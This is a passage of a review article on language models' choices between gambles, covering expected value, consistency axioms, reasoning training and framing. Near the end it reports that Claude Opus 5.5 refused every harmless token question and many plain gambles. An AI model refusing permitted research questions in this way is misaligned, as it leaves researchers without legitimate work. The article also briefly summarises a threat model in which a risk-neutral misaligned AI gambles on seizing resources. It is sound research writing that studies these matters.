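The researchers measured sensitivity to order by taking the gap between how often a model chose an option in each of the two orders, averaging it over the questions and subtracting the result from 1. If a model picks a gamble 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the gap for that question is 0.6. Order strongly affected conversational models but barely affected reasoning models. Requests for explanations also changed the choices of conversational models far more than those of reasoning models.

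People were much closer to the reasoning models in their sensitivity to order. But the researchers pooled the human responses, so opposite reactions from different people could cancel out.

The gain-loss measure is harder to interpret. It gives a perfect score to a chooser who takes an option when it is a gain and rejects it when it is a loss. Expected value requires this reversal, but the axioms do not, because winning $5,000 and losing $5,000 are different outcomes. Someone who is always averse to risk might take a sure $3,500 over an 80% chance of winning $5,000. She would also choose to lose $3,500 for certain over an 80% chance of losing $5,000, since the gamble has a worse average and more risk. Her choices are consistent, but she scores zero on that pair. The conversational models' low scores therefore show that they were not risk neutral, but the scores alone don't show that their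 choices were inconsistent.

### Choosing from a list of past outcomes

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, explain that people who learn the odds from experience behave as if they give rare events too little weight. When people read the odds instead, they usually give rare events too much weight.

Ge and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which the model reads a list of past payoffs for each option and then chooses once. They call the resulting change in behaviour the description-history gap. Every leading model chose less like the risk-neutral agent and more like people when it saw histories. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. People, by contrast, chose more like the risk-neutral agent when they saw histories.

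Eight of every nine questions used histories, so the overall correlations mostly reflect this harder task. With stated odds, conversational models were closer to risk neutral than those correlations indicate. When the researchers fitted behavioural formulas to the choices, the utility exponents of Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini Flash were between 0.84 and 0.95, where 1 means risk neutral. GPT-4.1's was lower, at 0.51. Conversational models differed from reasoning models mainly in choosing more randomly.

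The researchers acknowledge that these exponents are rough. GPT-5.1's exponent was 1.33, which would normally indicate risk-seeking choices, but its fitted formula also underweights small probabilities. Together, the two distortions still favour the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs.

Arithmetic may explain the gap, because a model that answers at once has to average two lists internally, while a reasoning model can count the wins and divide. If so, longer lists should cause more trouble, but the leading conversational models were further from expected value with 20 outcomes than with 100. The researchers drew only four histories of each length for every version of a pair, so an unusual draw could have influenced this result.

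The two options in pair 1 differ by 36 cents in expected value, but in random histories of 20 outcomes their averages would typically differ by about $12, and would favour option B almost as often as option A. Histories therefore turn a near-tie into a clear choice for anyone who works out the averages, which may be part of why people did better with them. The reference agent presumably also used the averages of the outcomes shown, since otherwise no model could have matched it almost perfectly.

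Judging a gamble by the average of its past outcomes isn't always sensible when the prize is rare. About 12% of 20-outcome histories for a 10% chance of $7 would contain no wins. The agent would treat such a gamble as worthless, but a careful chooser might suspect that it sometimes pays. Even so, real decisions more often come with records of past outcomes than with exact odds. Ge and colleagues warn in their slides that tests using only stated odds may overstate how rational models are.

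### One sentence or a mathematical explanation

Most models made choices closer to expected value when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for the choice alone. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. Both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku further from expected value.

The reasoning models differed in how much their answers changed with the prompt. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B hardly changed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the same pattern as the conversational models. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think gave similar answers when the prompt asked for no explanation or a short one, but their answers changed significantly when it asked for mathematics.

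Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models, which lack training in mathematical reasoning, respond to the mathematical prompt with more words but no better choices. This suggestion doesn't explain why two reasoning models also changed, and it assumes that the mathematics could influence the choice. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model that followed that order would choose before explaining, and its explanation could only justify that choice. The request itself may still have changed the choice, since any change to a prompt can.

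This may be why the result looks so different from the earlier GPT-4o result, in which the model's predictions moved close to expected value when it wrote a chain of thought first. Ge and colleagues note that they did not compare explaining before choosing with explaining after. Some models may also have begun with the calculation anyway and reached the 1,024-token limit before naming an option. The researchers counted such replies as invalid and left them out of the choice shares, so the remaining answers could be unrepresentative.

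### Training or thinking at the time of the answer

The paper's main evidence on causes comes from three pairs of open models, each with a conversational version and a version trained for mathematics or reasoning. The table shows how sharply each model's choices responded to differences in value, according to the fitted formula. Higher numbers mean the choices were less random, and the researchers capped them at 1,000.

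| Model | Stated odds | Histories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 48 | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1,000 | 913 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 220 | 4.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 | 702 |

With stated odds, the version trained for mathematics or reasoning was much sharper in all three pairs. Larger models generally came closer both to expected value and to people, but size cannot explain the differences within a pair. Ge and colleagues therefore conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups. However, Qwen2.5-Math lost its advantage when given histories instead of stated odds.

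The comparison also can't show whether the gap comes from different training, from the reasoning a model writes just before it chooses, or from both. A thinking model such as Qwen3-30B-Thinking reasons before it picks a letter, regardless of the prompt's instructions about explanations. The conversational models had instructions to start with the letter.

To separate the effect of reasoning training from that of written reasoning, researchers would have to test each model with and without written reasoning before the choice. Earlier results cover part of that comparison. The Qwen3 models that Tak and colleagues tested had been through reasoning training, yet their choices often responded weakly to expected value when thinking was off. GPT-4o, a conversational model, followed expected value closely once it wrote a chain of thought. These results suggest that writing the reasoning matters a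 great deal, and that training may matter largely because it makes models reason without being asked. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence comes from different models and tasks.

Olmo 3's training also makes it harder to attribute the difference to mathematical training alone. Each version first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practises on problems with checkable solutions. The developers started the conversational 7-billion-parameter version from the reasoning version's first checkpoint, so it had already received some reasoning training, but it still chose like a conversational model. Later training may have overwritten what it learned, or the cause may be that it no longer reasoned before answering.

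Ge and colleagues tested six of the intermediate checkpoints and found no systematic effect of the second and third stages. They suggest that the first stage may account for most of the difference. This looks right for stated odds, because the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's choices were already almost perfectly regular after the first stage. It looks less certain for histories, where the correlation between that model's choices and the fitted formula was 0.61 after the first stage, 0.96 after the second and 1.00 at the end. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the correlation was already 0.95 after the first stage.

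A single sequence of checkpoints can't isolate the effect of one training stage, because each stage builds on what the model has already learned. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five paths, including two that apply the second and third methods in opposite orders. Nobody appears to have done the same for choices between gambles.

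### Reasoning models that fit no utility function

An earlier comparison seems to point the other way. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, had six small open models choose between randomly generated lotteries. They fitted many kinds of utility function to each model's choices and used the best one to predict choices they had held back. The predictions were right 93.9% of the time for the conversational Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% for the conversational Qwen2.5 7B. The figure was 73.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, it was 60.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

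Some of this unpredictability could come from risk neutrality. In part of the data, both lotteries had the same expected value. A risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either, so its choices may follow no pattern that a utility function could capture. Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models often got stuck in their reasoning without giving a final answer, or gave different recommendations for different situations instead of one choice. A forced-choice test is poorly suited to both kinds of response. Reasoning models may still follow expected value when one lottery's is clearly higher, but the results show that reasoning training doesn't guarantee regular choices in a small model.

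The same team showed that further training can give a model almost any attitude to risk. They generated choices from a target utility function and trained the models to prefer those choices. The targets included mild caution, strong caution, a taste for risk and the loss-averse pattern typical of people. After training, the models' choices matched the target function's in 84.6% to 98.3% of new two-option questions. Including up to 40 example choices in the prompt, instead of training the models, did not work. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also reports training an open model to match chosen levels of risk aversion with high precision.

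Some researchers want to move models away from maximizing expected value. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI system with bad goals would be safer if it were risk-averse about resources, because people could then afford to pay it to cooperate. A risk-neutral system might prefer a small chance of seizing far more.

The researchers wrote descriptions of a model whose utility for x dollars is u(x) = −e^(−0.01x). A model with this utility function is indifferent between a 50% chance of $100 and a sure $38. One copy of the model read the description and acted as a teacher, and the researchers trained another copy to answer the same way without seeing the description.

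The training worked better on some models than on others. The team changed the format of the questions, for example by describing the odds in words or having the model act through a software tool. Averaged over four such changes, the best versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on worked gambles. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model that learned from the description answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question close to the intended point of indifference.

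These experiments weaken the case for a simple link between training and rationality. Training on mathematics may move a model toward maximizing expected value, but training on other examples can give the same kind of model a different utility function, which may satisfy the axioms just as well.

### Penalising violations during training

Developers could also train for consistency without choosing a utility function in advance. Andrews proposes generating artificial choice problems, collecting the model's answers, and adding a penalty to the training objective when the answers contradict each other. The paper describes three penalties.

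- Probabilities: the penalty is the profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and of no rain at 50%. A bettor could sell it half of a $1 ticket on each, collecting 30 + 25 = 55 cents, and would have to pay out only 50 cents. The penalty is 0.05.
- Budget choices: the penalty is 1 minus Afriat's efficiency index. For the earlier chooser who put $20 in one account and $40 in the other, it is 0.2.
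- Choices under uncertainty: the penalty measures how far the choices are from fitting any single set of beliefs combined with any cautious or risk-neutral utility function. For the same chooser it is 0.5, because the contradiction disappears only if each $40 payoff counts as no more than the $20 one.

The third penalty covers cases where a model states coherent probabilities and divides budgets sensibly but fails to use its probabilities when it chooses. The other penalties can miss this fault. Andrews found no existing test of this kind on language models' choices.

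To make the training robust, Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways and counting any conflict between the answers as a violation. A second model could search for problems that expose new contradictions. Each batch would give the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, since different roles need not share the same beliefs.

*Position* (2026) argues more broadly that developers should optimise models for consistency across related questions instead of specifying the right behaviour one question at a time. Andrews uses theorems such as Afriat's to decide which kinds of consistency to require.

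A model can incur no penalty and still give bad answers. For example, splitting every budget equally would incur no budget penalty, and training might well push a model toward such a rule because it is easy to learn. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals. The choice of axioms matters too, because the third penalty would also discourage preferring known odds to unknown ones, which some people consider reasonable.

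Andrews reports no training experiment but reviews related ones, mostly about probabilities. In one, fine-tuning on a measure of self-consistency reduced contradictions in models' predictions. In another, reinforcement learning on the outcomes of real events reduced contradictions between forecasts, even though the training rewarded only accuracy. Similarly, a model that gets better at the arithmetic of gambles may become more consistent as a by-product.

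Aguiar and Kashaev warn that the proposed penalty could disturb training in unexpected ways and would require developers to decide how heavily to weight it. Instead, they trained Chronos-2, a forecasting model, on artificial purchase histories from 50,000 simulated consumers who obeyed the axiom of revealed preference. Its errors in predicting real people's choices fell by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over the next 5 to 15 choices. But Chronos-2 forecasts sequences of numbers and makes no choices of its own, so the result doesn't show that a language model would choose more consistently after such training.

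Other training methods may even make models less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes newer ways of learning from human feedback that don't assume preferences are transitive, because the combined preferences of many people can form cycles. According to the survey, nobody has run revealed-preference tests on models trained with these methods.

Andrews's penalties could also help separate the effects of training from those of thinking. Researchers could train a model with the penalties applied only to its immediate answers, then test it on unfamiliar gambles with thinking off. If its choices were consistent and did not follow some trivial rule, training alone would have produced an improvement that has so far mostly come with written reasoning.

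## Older and newer models on numeric gambles and realistic decisions

Reasoning models are often newer than the conversational models they are compared with, as with GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of model generation directly in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a paper from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They found that newer models were mostly closer to risk neutrality and less sensitive to wording, but several of the newest became cautious when the sums were large or the task was to invest a pension fund.

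### A ladder of sure amounts

In the basic question, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The tokens are points in a game, and the gamble is worth 10 on average. The researchers varied the sure amount from 5 to 15, asked each version 50 times, and fitted a curve to the share of sure choices. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

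A risk-neutral model has a certainty equivalent of 10, but its score on this ladder depends on what it does when the sure amount is exactly 10. If it always takes the sure 10, it switches from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10, so the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 9.5. If it splits ties evenly, it scores 10, and if it always gambles on a tie, it scores 10.5. Recent models tend to take the sure amount in a tie. In Marks and Vollberg's data, GPT-5.2 gambled in 28% of ties and Gemini 3 Flash in 26%.

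Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat 9.5 as perfect risk neutrality, but a slightly cautious model that values the gamble at 9.2 tokens would give the same eleven answers and get the same score. Adding sure amounts of 9.25, 9.5 and 9.75 would distinguish this model from a risk-neutral one.

### Five generations of OpenAI models

Fifteen OpenAI models from five generations answered this question. Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 had an average score of 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. These scores mean that GPT-4.1 would on average give up about a quarter of the gamble's expected value to avoid the risk, while GPT-5.6 would give up almost nothing.

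The smaller models' scores changed less regularly. The score of the smallest size, nano, fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4. GPT-4.1 mini scored 10.02, which the researchers call risk seeking, although a risk-neutral model that splits ties evenly would score almost the same. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes scored within half a token of 9.5.

Each model answered with and without prompted chain of thought. The early models were closer to risk neutrality when they reasoned in the reply, and also when they saw all eleven sure amounts together instead of one at a time. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both conditions make it easier to work out the expected value and compare it with the sure amount.

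The researchers kept the built-in thinking modes off throughout this series, so thinking mode does not explain the trend across generations. Half of the conditions asked for a direct answer, which suggests that GPT-5.6 followed expected value even when it wrote no reasoning. It may have done the calculation internally, since half of 20 is very easy to compute. A gamble with five unequal prizes would better test whether newer models still benefit from writing out their reasoning.

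### Rewording the same gamble

Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish stability from consistency. A model is stable if its choices stay the same under changes that should not matter, such as reordering the options. It is consistent if its attitude to risk stays the same across larger changes, such as higher stakes or a different kind of prize. Instability is hard to defend, but there may be good reasons for a model to treat two situations differently.

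The researchers measured stability in four newer models by rewriting the token question in 37 ways, including in legal jargon and in the style of a detective novel. They also added single sentences such as "It is a Tuesday." The models ran at their default reasoning settings because reasoning cannot be turned off in several of them. The table shows how much the certainty equivalent varied, in tokens, so higher numbers mean less stability. The first row gives the standard deviation across repeated runs, and the others give the largest difference between versions.

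| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four. The paper's text calls it "substantially more stable" than the others, which is the opposite of what the numbers show. The figures for rewording and added sentences leave out the most extreme fifth of the versions, so the full range for Opus 5 may be wider.

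The zeros are impressive, but the ladder can't detect small shifts. A model whose certainty equivalent moved from 9.1 to 9.9 tokens would still take the gamble at 9 and the sure amount at 10, so its score would not change. The added sentences also weren't all irrelevant. One told the model that the tokens "matter a great deal", and someone might reasonably be more careful when more is at stake.

### From $10 to $10 million

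Each gamble in the stakes test was in dollars and paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, with equal probability. A gamble worth $10 on average paid $5 or $15. The researchers raised the expected value in steps to $10 million and measured the risk premium, the share of expected value that a model would give up to avoid the gamble.

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
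|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

At the top of the range, Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million for certain instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Two smaller models with downloadable weights, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every level.

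The models were probably not cautious because they failed to calculate, since the prompt stated the expected value and asked them to explain their reasoning before answering. Ties don't explain the caution either, because the sure amounts were spaced only 2.5% of the expected value apart.

Caution that grows with the stakes can satisfy all four axioms. Suppose someone with $6 million uses Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and judges gambles by their effect on total wealth. She would be practically risk-neutral about the $10 gamble, but would give up about 8% of the $10 million one to avoid the risk. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same premiums at the two ends of the range. The square-root chooser, who considers only the payoffs, would give up 6.7% at every level.

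The premiums at $10 are harder to justify. A model that values an even chance of $5 or $15 at $9 is indifferent between taking and refusing an even bet to lose $4 or gain $6. If someone refuses this bet at every level of wealth, Rabin's argument implies that the value of an extra dollar falls by at least a third with each $10 she gains. After she gains $120, an extra dollar would be worth less than 1% of its original value to her.

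Training may be one source of the caution. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a study of 50 language models, found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty systematically increased risk aversion. This could explain why a model is cautious in general, but not why its caution grows with the stakes. Models may also have learned from records of people, who became more cautious as stakes rose in well-known experiments with real money.

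Some models gave different results on another set of bare money gambles. Llama 4 Maverick valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at about $123, and GLM-5.2 valued it at $65. The square-root chooser would value it at $100. These gambles had a wider spread than those in the stakes test, but that alone doesn't seem enough to explain Llama's risk aversion. The stakes prompt printed the expected value, which may have moved Llama's answers there toward risk neutrality.

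### Tokens for a model, a person or another AI

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the tokens. The model decided either for itself or on behalf of a person or another AI, whose preferences it had to estimate. The table gives certainty equivalents for the same 50% chance of 20 tokens.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
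| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The first five models were all more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. For Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, the change is too large to come from ties alone. Llama's change may come entirely from ties, because a risk-neutral model's score falls from 10.5 to 9.5 if it switches from gambling on ties to taking the sure amount. Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B, like GPT-5.6 Sol, did not reliably distinguish between the three recipients.

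Mikaelson and colleagues interpret this indifference as a strong commitment to maximising expected value. But the models' task was to estimate the person's preferences, and most people are somewhat risk averse. A score of 9.5 may therefore be a poor prediction of what the person wants, and Opus 5's 7.98 a better one. Clatterbuck's *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* discusses ways to match a model's attitude to risk with its user's, including imitating the user's choices and putting instructions in the prompt.

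A further test changed what the tokens determined. Each token was worth $10 for a person, while more tokens for an AI meant either more computer processors or stronger steering of its future replies toward helpful and aligned behaviour. The researchers did not try to convince the models that any of this would happen.

Eight of the nine models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to at least one of these consequences. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were toward caution. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for its own tokens fell by 0.51 when the tokens determined processors and by 1.06 when they determined steering. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not respond to either of these but became 0.67 tokens more cautious when a person stood to receive money.

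### Thirteen realistic decisions

The most demanding questions described practical decisions, six about human affairs and seven about AI systems. In each, the model chose between a certain result and a gamble with equal chances of a better or a worse one. For example, a transport director could have a subway extension finished in 7.5 years for certain, or choose a method that would take either 3 years or 12.

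Most newer models were close to risk neutral in most of these cases. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen, giving up more than 20% of the expected value. It departed furthest from risk neutrality in a question about its own autonomy. One framework would let it make a fixed number of decisions per 100 without human review. The other would allow either 80 or 10, with both equally likely, for an average of 45. In one run, Opus 5 chose the fixed framework even though it allowed only 14.

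That choice may not show risk aversion. The ladder measures risk attitude only if the model wants more of what is offered, and Opus 5 wrote that it does not value independent decisions for their own sake. A model that prefers more human oversight would choose the fixed framework at almost every step, and the method would record extreme risk aversion.

The medical question has a different problem. One treatment gives patients 8.5 more years of life on average. With the other, half of the patients live 15 more years and half live 2, which also averages 8.5. This is a gamble for a single patient, but the model is choosing for all patients as a policymaker, so the total number of years is almost certain either way. A policymaker could reject the second treatment because it is unequal, or accept it despite disliking risk.

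Mikaelson and colleagues also tested how stable the cautious answers were when the scenarios were reworded. In scenarios where a bad result had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank, the certainty equivalent moved by only 1% to 6% of the distance between the worst and best outcomes. In scenarios where the bad result was just a lower number, such as less revenue, it moved by 15% to 24%. The researchers tentatively conclude that a model is stable when it can settle on one clear rule, whether or not that rule is to maximise expected value.

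A model that refused any chance of closing the bridge, however small, would still violate continuity. The experiments can't detect this, because every gamble had even odds. They also provide little evidence about how a model would treat a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, which may matter more for safety.

### A pension fund with fixed obligations

The pension question moved more models toward caution than any other question did. In it, the model manages the retirement savings of public school teachers and must put the portfolio into one of two funds for ten years. Meridian Growth will return either 12% or 2% a year, with equal probability, for an average of 7%. Harbour Index has a guaranteed return, which the researchers varied. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were all strongly averse to Meridian, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was also more cautious than it was on numeric gambles.

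Compounding alone does not justify this caution. Over ten years, each dollar in Meridian grows to 1.12¹⁰ ≈ $3.11 or 1.02¹⁰ ≈ $1.22, an average of $2.16. Harbour would have to return about 8.0% a year to match that average. An investor who is risk-neutral about final wealth should therefore choose Meridian over a certain 7.5%, although this choice counts as risk seeking on the ladder, which is based on annual returns. Even the square-root chooser would require about 7.5% from Harbour, while someone with logarithmic utility would accept 6.9%.

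Compounding can favour caution if the return is drawn afresh every year. A fund that alternates between 12% and 2% grows at the geometric mean, √(1.12 × 1.02) − 1 ≈ 6.9%, rather than 7%. An investor who wants the fastest long-run growth should therefore accept slightly less than 7% from a safe fund. Peters (2026) reports in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* that people adjusted their risk-taking in this way when their winnings compounded instead of adding up. The pension question, however, has only one draw for the whole decade, and the difference would be tiny even with yearly draws.

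The stronger argument for Harbour is that the fund has pensions to pay. Suppose it holds $100 million and will owe $170 million in ten years. At Harbour's guaranteed 5.5% a year, the money grows to $171 million, enough to pay every pension. In Meridian it grows to either $311 million or $122 million, with an even chance of each, and the lower amount leaves the fund $48 million short. If the manager cares only about the pensions paid, Harbour is worth $170 million to her and Meridian is worth 0.5 × 170 + 0.5 × 122 = $146 million. She should choose Harbour despite its lower expected return. Her utility rises with each dollar up to $170 million and is flat after that, so her choice satisfies all four axioms.

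The answer reverses if the fund owes more than about $220 million. With a debt of $240 million, Harbour can pay only $171 million, while Meridian would pay $181 million on average. The prompt does not include the size of the debt, so the model has to assume a figure. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose Harbour at a guaranteed 5% in one run and Meridian in another. Stating the debt in the prompt would show whether the models are following a principle or just reacting to the word "pension".

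### Predictable choices and ignored context

In a broader comparison, Mikaelson and colleagues tested an older and a newer model from each of seven families. They first measured each model's attitude to gambles without context, then checked whether adding a recipient, a consequence or a realistic story changed that attitude. It changed in 65 of 131 usable cases for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones.

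Four families account for the whole decline.

| Older and newer model | Cases moved by context, older | Cases moved by context, newer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 5 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.8 Flash | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 Pro | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, Kimi and GLM together | 26 | 40 |

The last row, calculated by subtraction, shows an increase, but context did not necessarily make those three families less rational. Llama 4 Maverick was cautious about gambles without a story and close to risk neutral when there was one, and that shift toward neutrality counts as an effect of context under this method.

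The comparison also can't separate the effect of thinking from that of being a newer model, since GPT-4o, for example, has no thinking mode and GPT-5.6 Sol does. Better arithmetic seems to explain little of the change, because when the older models chose the option with the lower expected value, they usually still stated the expected value correctly in their replies.

If a model treats a hospital budget like a bare gamble with the same numbers, whoever deploys it can predict its decisions from a few simple tests. But even GPT-5.6 Sol, whose choices barely changed when the researchers reworded the question, became more cautious at high stakes, so tests with $1,000 may not predict how it handles $10 million.

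Neutrality toward money gambles may not carry over to other kinds of question either. Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality on gambles from $10 to $10 million. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested it and five other models on scenarios worded as gains or as losses. Without extra information, Llama chose the safe option 84% of the time with gain wording and 5% with loss wording, the largest gap of the six.

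Mikaelson and colleagues worry that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol ignore legal and moral constraints and treat every situation as a calculation. The concern is reasonable, but their scenarios give it only limited support, because most do not state a law or duty that the riskier option would break. GPT-5.6 Sol did depart from expected value when the subject was a pension, where the duty to protect savers is well known. A more direct test would add an explicit rule, such as a legal minimum for a pension fund's reserves, and check whether the model still follows it as the gamble becomes more attractive.

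Greater capability also does not always lead a model to follow expected value. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that models with similar scores on reasoning and knowledge tests had systematically different attitudes to risk across three tasks. Opus 5 fits this pattern, since it can calculate expected values as well as its rivals but more often gives other considerations priority.

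### Refusals and the newest models

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. It refused every question about tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no consequence. It also refused up to a third of the calls in some sets of bare gambles. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls.

The paper describes Opus 5.5 as extremely risk averse, but a refusal does not show which option a model prefers. Opus 5.5 refused the autonomy question in 89% of calls when the gamble came first and in 1% when the fixed framework came first. The researchers think the wording triggered the refusals, but the safety filter returned no reason for them.

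There seem to be no published gamble tests of still newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The closest result is for GPT-6 Luna, another recent OpenAI model. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose between Apple Watches that differed in size, colour, price and other features. They told each model that it was spending its own money and had to reply with only the number of its choice.

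Chang and colleagues then tested whether any mixture of rankings could produce the observed choice frequencies. No mixture could for either model, and GPT-6 Luna was significantly further from passing than DeepSeek V4 Flash. So a very recent model can still fail a consistency test when the options have no expected value to calculate. The experiment did not compare different amounts of reasoning, so it does not show whether thinking first would have helped.

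## What the written reasoning shows, and what happens when it is disturbed

Written reasoning could move a model's choices toward expected value by giving the model a number it would otherwise lack, or by making it act on a number it already has. Choices alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so Mikaelson and colleagues also examined the models' written explanations of their choices.

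### Expected values in 13,538 replies

The researchers collected all 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. The replies came from the older and newer models of seven families, on the realistic decisions and the token gamble that paid a person money. They were the answers a user would see, not hidden thinking traces.

Two language models from other developers, Qwen3.7-Max and Inkling, classified the replies. The researchers gave them the question, the choice and the correct expected values, but not the name of the model that had written the reply. A third model settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two models, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.66 to 0.95 on the questions the researchers used.

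Eleven of the 14 models stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies in which they then chose against it. Miscalculation explained at most 5% of these choices for any model outside the GLM family, where it reached 11%. More often, the models let the story outweigh the number, particularly GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models became more consistent because they were more likely to act on expected value, not because they had learned to compute it.

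That conclusion is convincing for most of the families, but less so for two. When GPT-4o chose against expected value, it stated no expected value 48% of the time, and Llama 3.3 stated none 69% of the time. Across all its choices, GPT-4o stated one 54% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's newer model therefore calculates expected value more often and also follows the result more often.

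The judges also classified 6,311 replies in which models had followed expected value. In all seven families, the newer model was more likely not to mention the story at all. The share of such replies rose most in the GPT family, from 35% to 93%. A model can take a story into account without mentioning it, so shorter explanations could account for part of the increase. The judges agreed little on whether replies that did discuss the story had deliberately set it aside (kappa 0.22), and the researchers dropped that question.

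The arithmetic in this experiment was easy because every gamble had two equally likely outcomes. Calculation may matter more when a model has to answer immediately or the gamble is more complicated. In the earlier experiment with 9,831 gambles, GPT-4o's predictions followed expected value closely only when it wrote a chain of thought first, which suggests that it often lacked a usable estimate of expected value when it answered immediately. So thinking may help in both ways, depending on the model and the difficulty of the gamble.

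In 82 replies, mostly from newer models and mostly about the pension fund, the model calculated a number better suited to the problem than the plain average, such as expected wealth after ten years of compounding. The first round of coding wrongly marked these replies as errors. In 53 of them, the model still chose the option with the higher expected value.

Llama 4 Maverick was more cautious about bare gambles than about realistic decisions, and its replies suggest why. Without a story, it treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as unknown and assumed one. The attitude it assumed changed with the size of the stakes. When a story named the decision maker and the purpose, it did not need to assume an attitude to risk.

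### Opposite answers about one pension fund

Calculating expected value correctly may do little to determine which option a model chooses. In two replies to the pension question with the safe fund at 5% a year, Claude Opus 5 correctly calculated that a dollar would grow to $1.63 in the safe fund and to an average of $2.16 in the risky fund ($3.11 or $1.22), but it chose the safe fund in one reply and the risky fund in the other.

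Both also considered an investor more cautious than one with logarithmic utility. They used a standard formula in which a single number, γ, measures caution. Logarithmic utility corresponds to γ = 1. For any other γ, the sure final amount that is as good as the risky fund is

W = (0.5 × 3.11^(1−γ) + 0.5 × 1.22^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)).

The reply that chose the safe fund correctly stated that this fund was better at a γ of about 5. W is then about $1.44, equivalent to a sure return of 3.7% a year. The other reply stated that even at γ = 10, the risky fund was as good as a sure 5.9%, but the correct figure is 2.8%. Applying the formula to one year's return instead of ten years' growth gives 5.9%, so the model seems to have made that mistake. The safe fund is better for anyone with a γ above about 2.8.

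Both replies had the expected value right, so this mistake would not count as an expected-value error. A reader also cannot tell whether the wrong figure led the model to the risky fund or the model was already leaning that way and produced the figure to support it. Gemini 3.8 Flash also defended both choices by citing the fund's duty to pay pensions. In one reply it argued that a 2% return would endanger the pensions, and in another that a sure 5% would fall short of the 6.5% to 7.5% that such funds usually assume.

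### How models break ties

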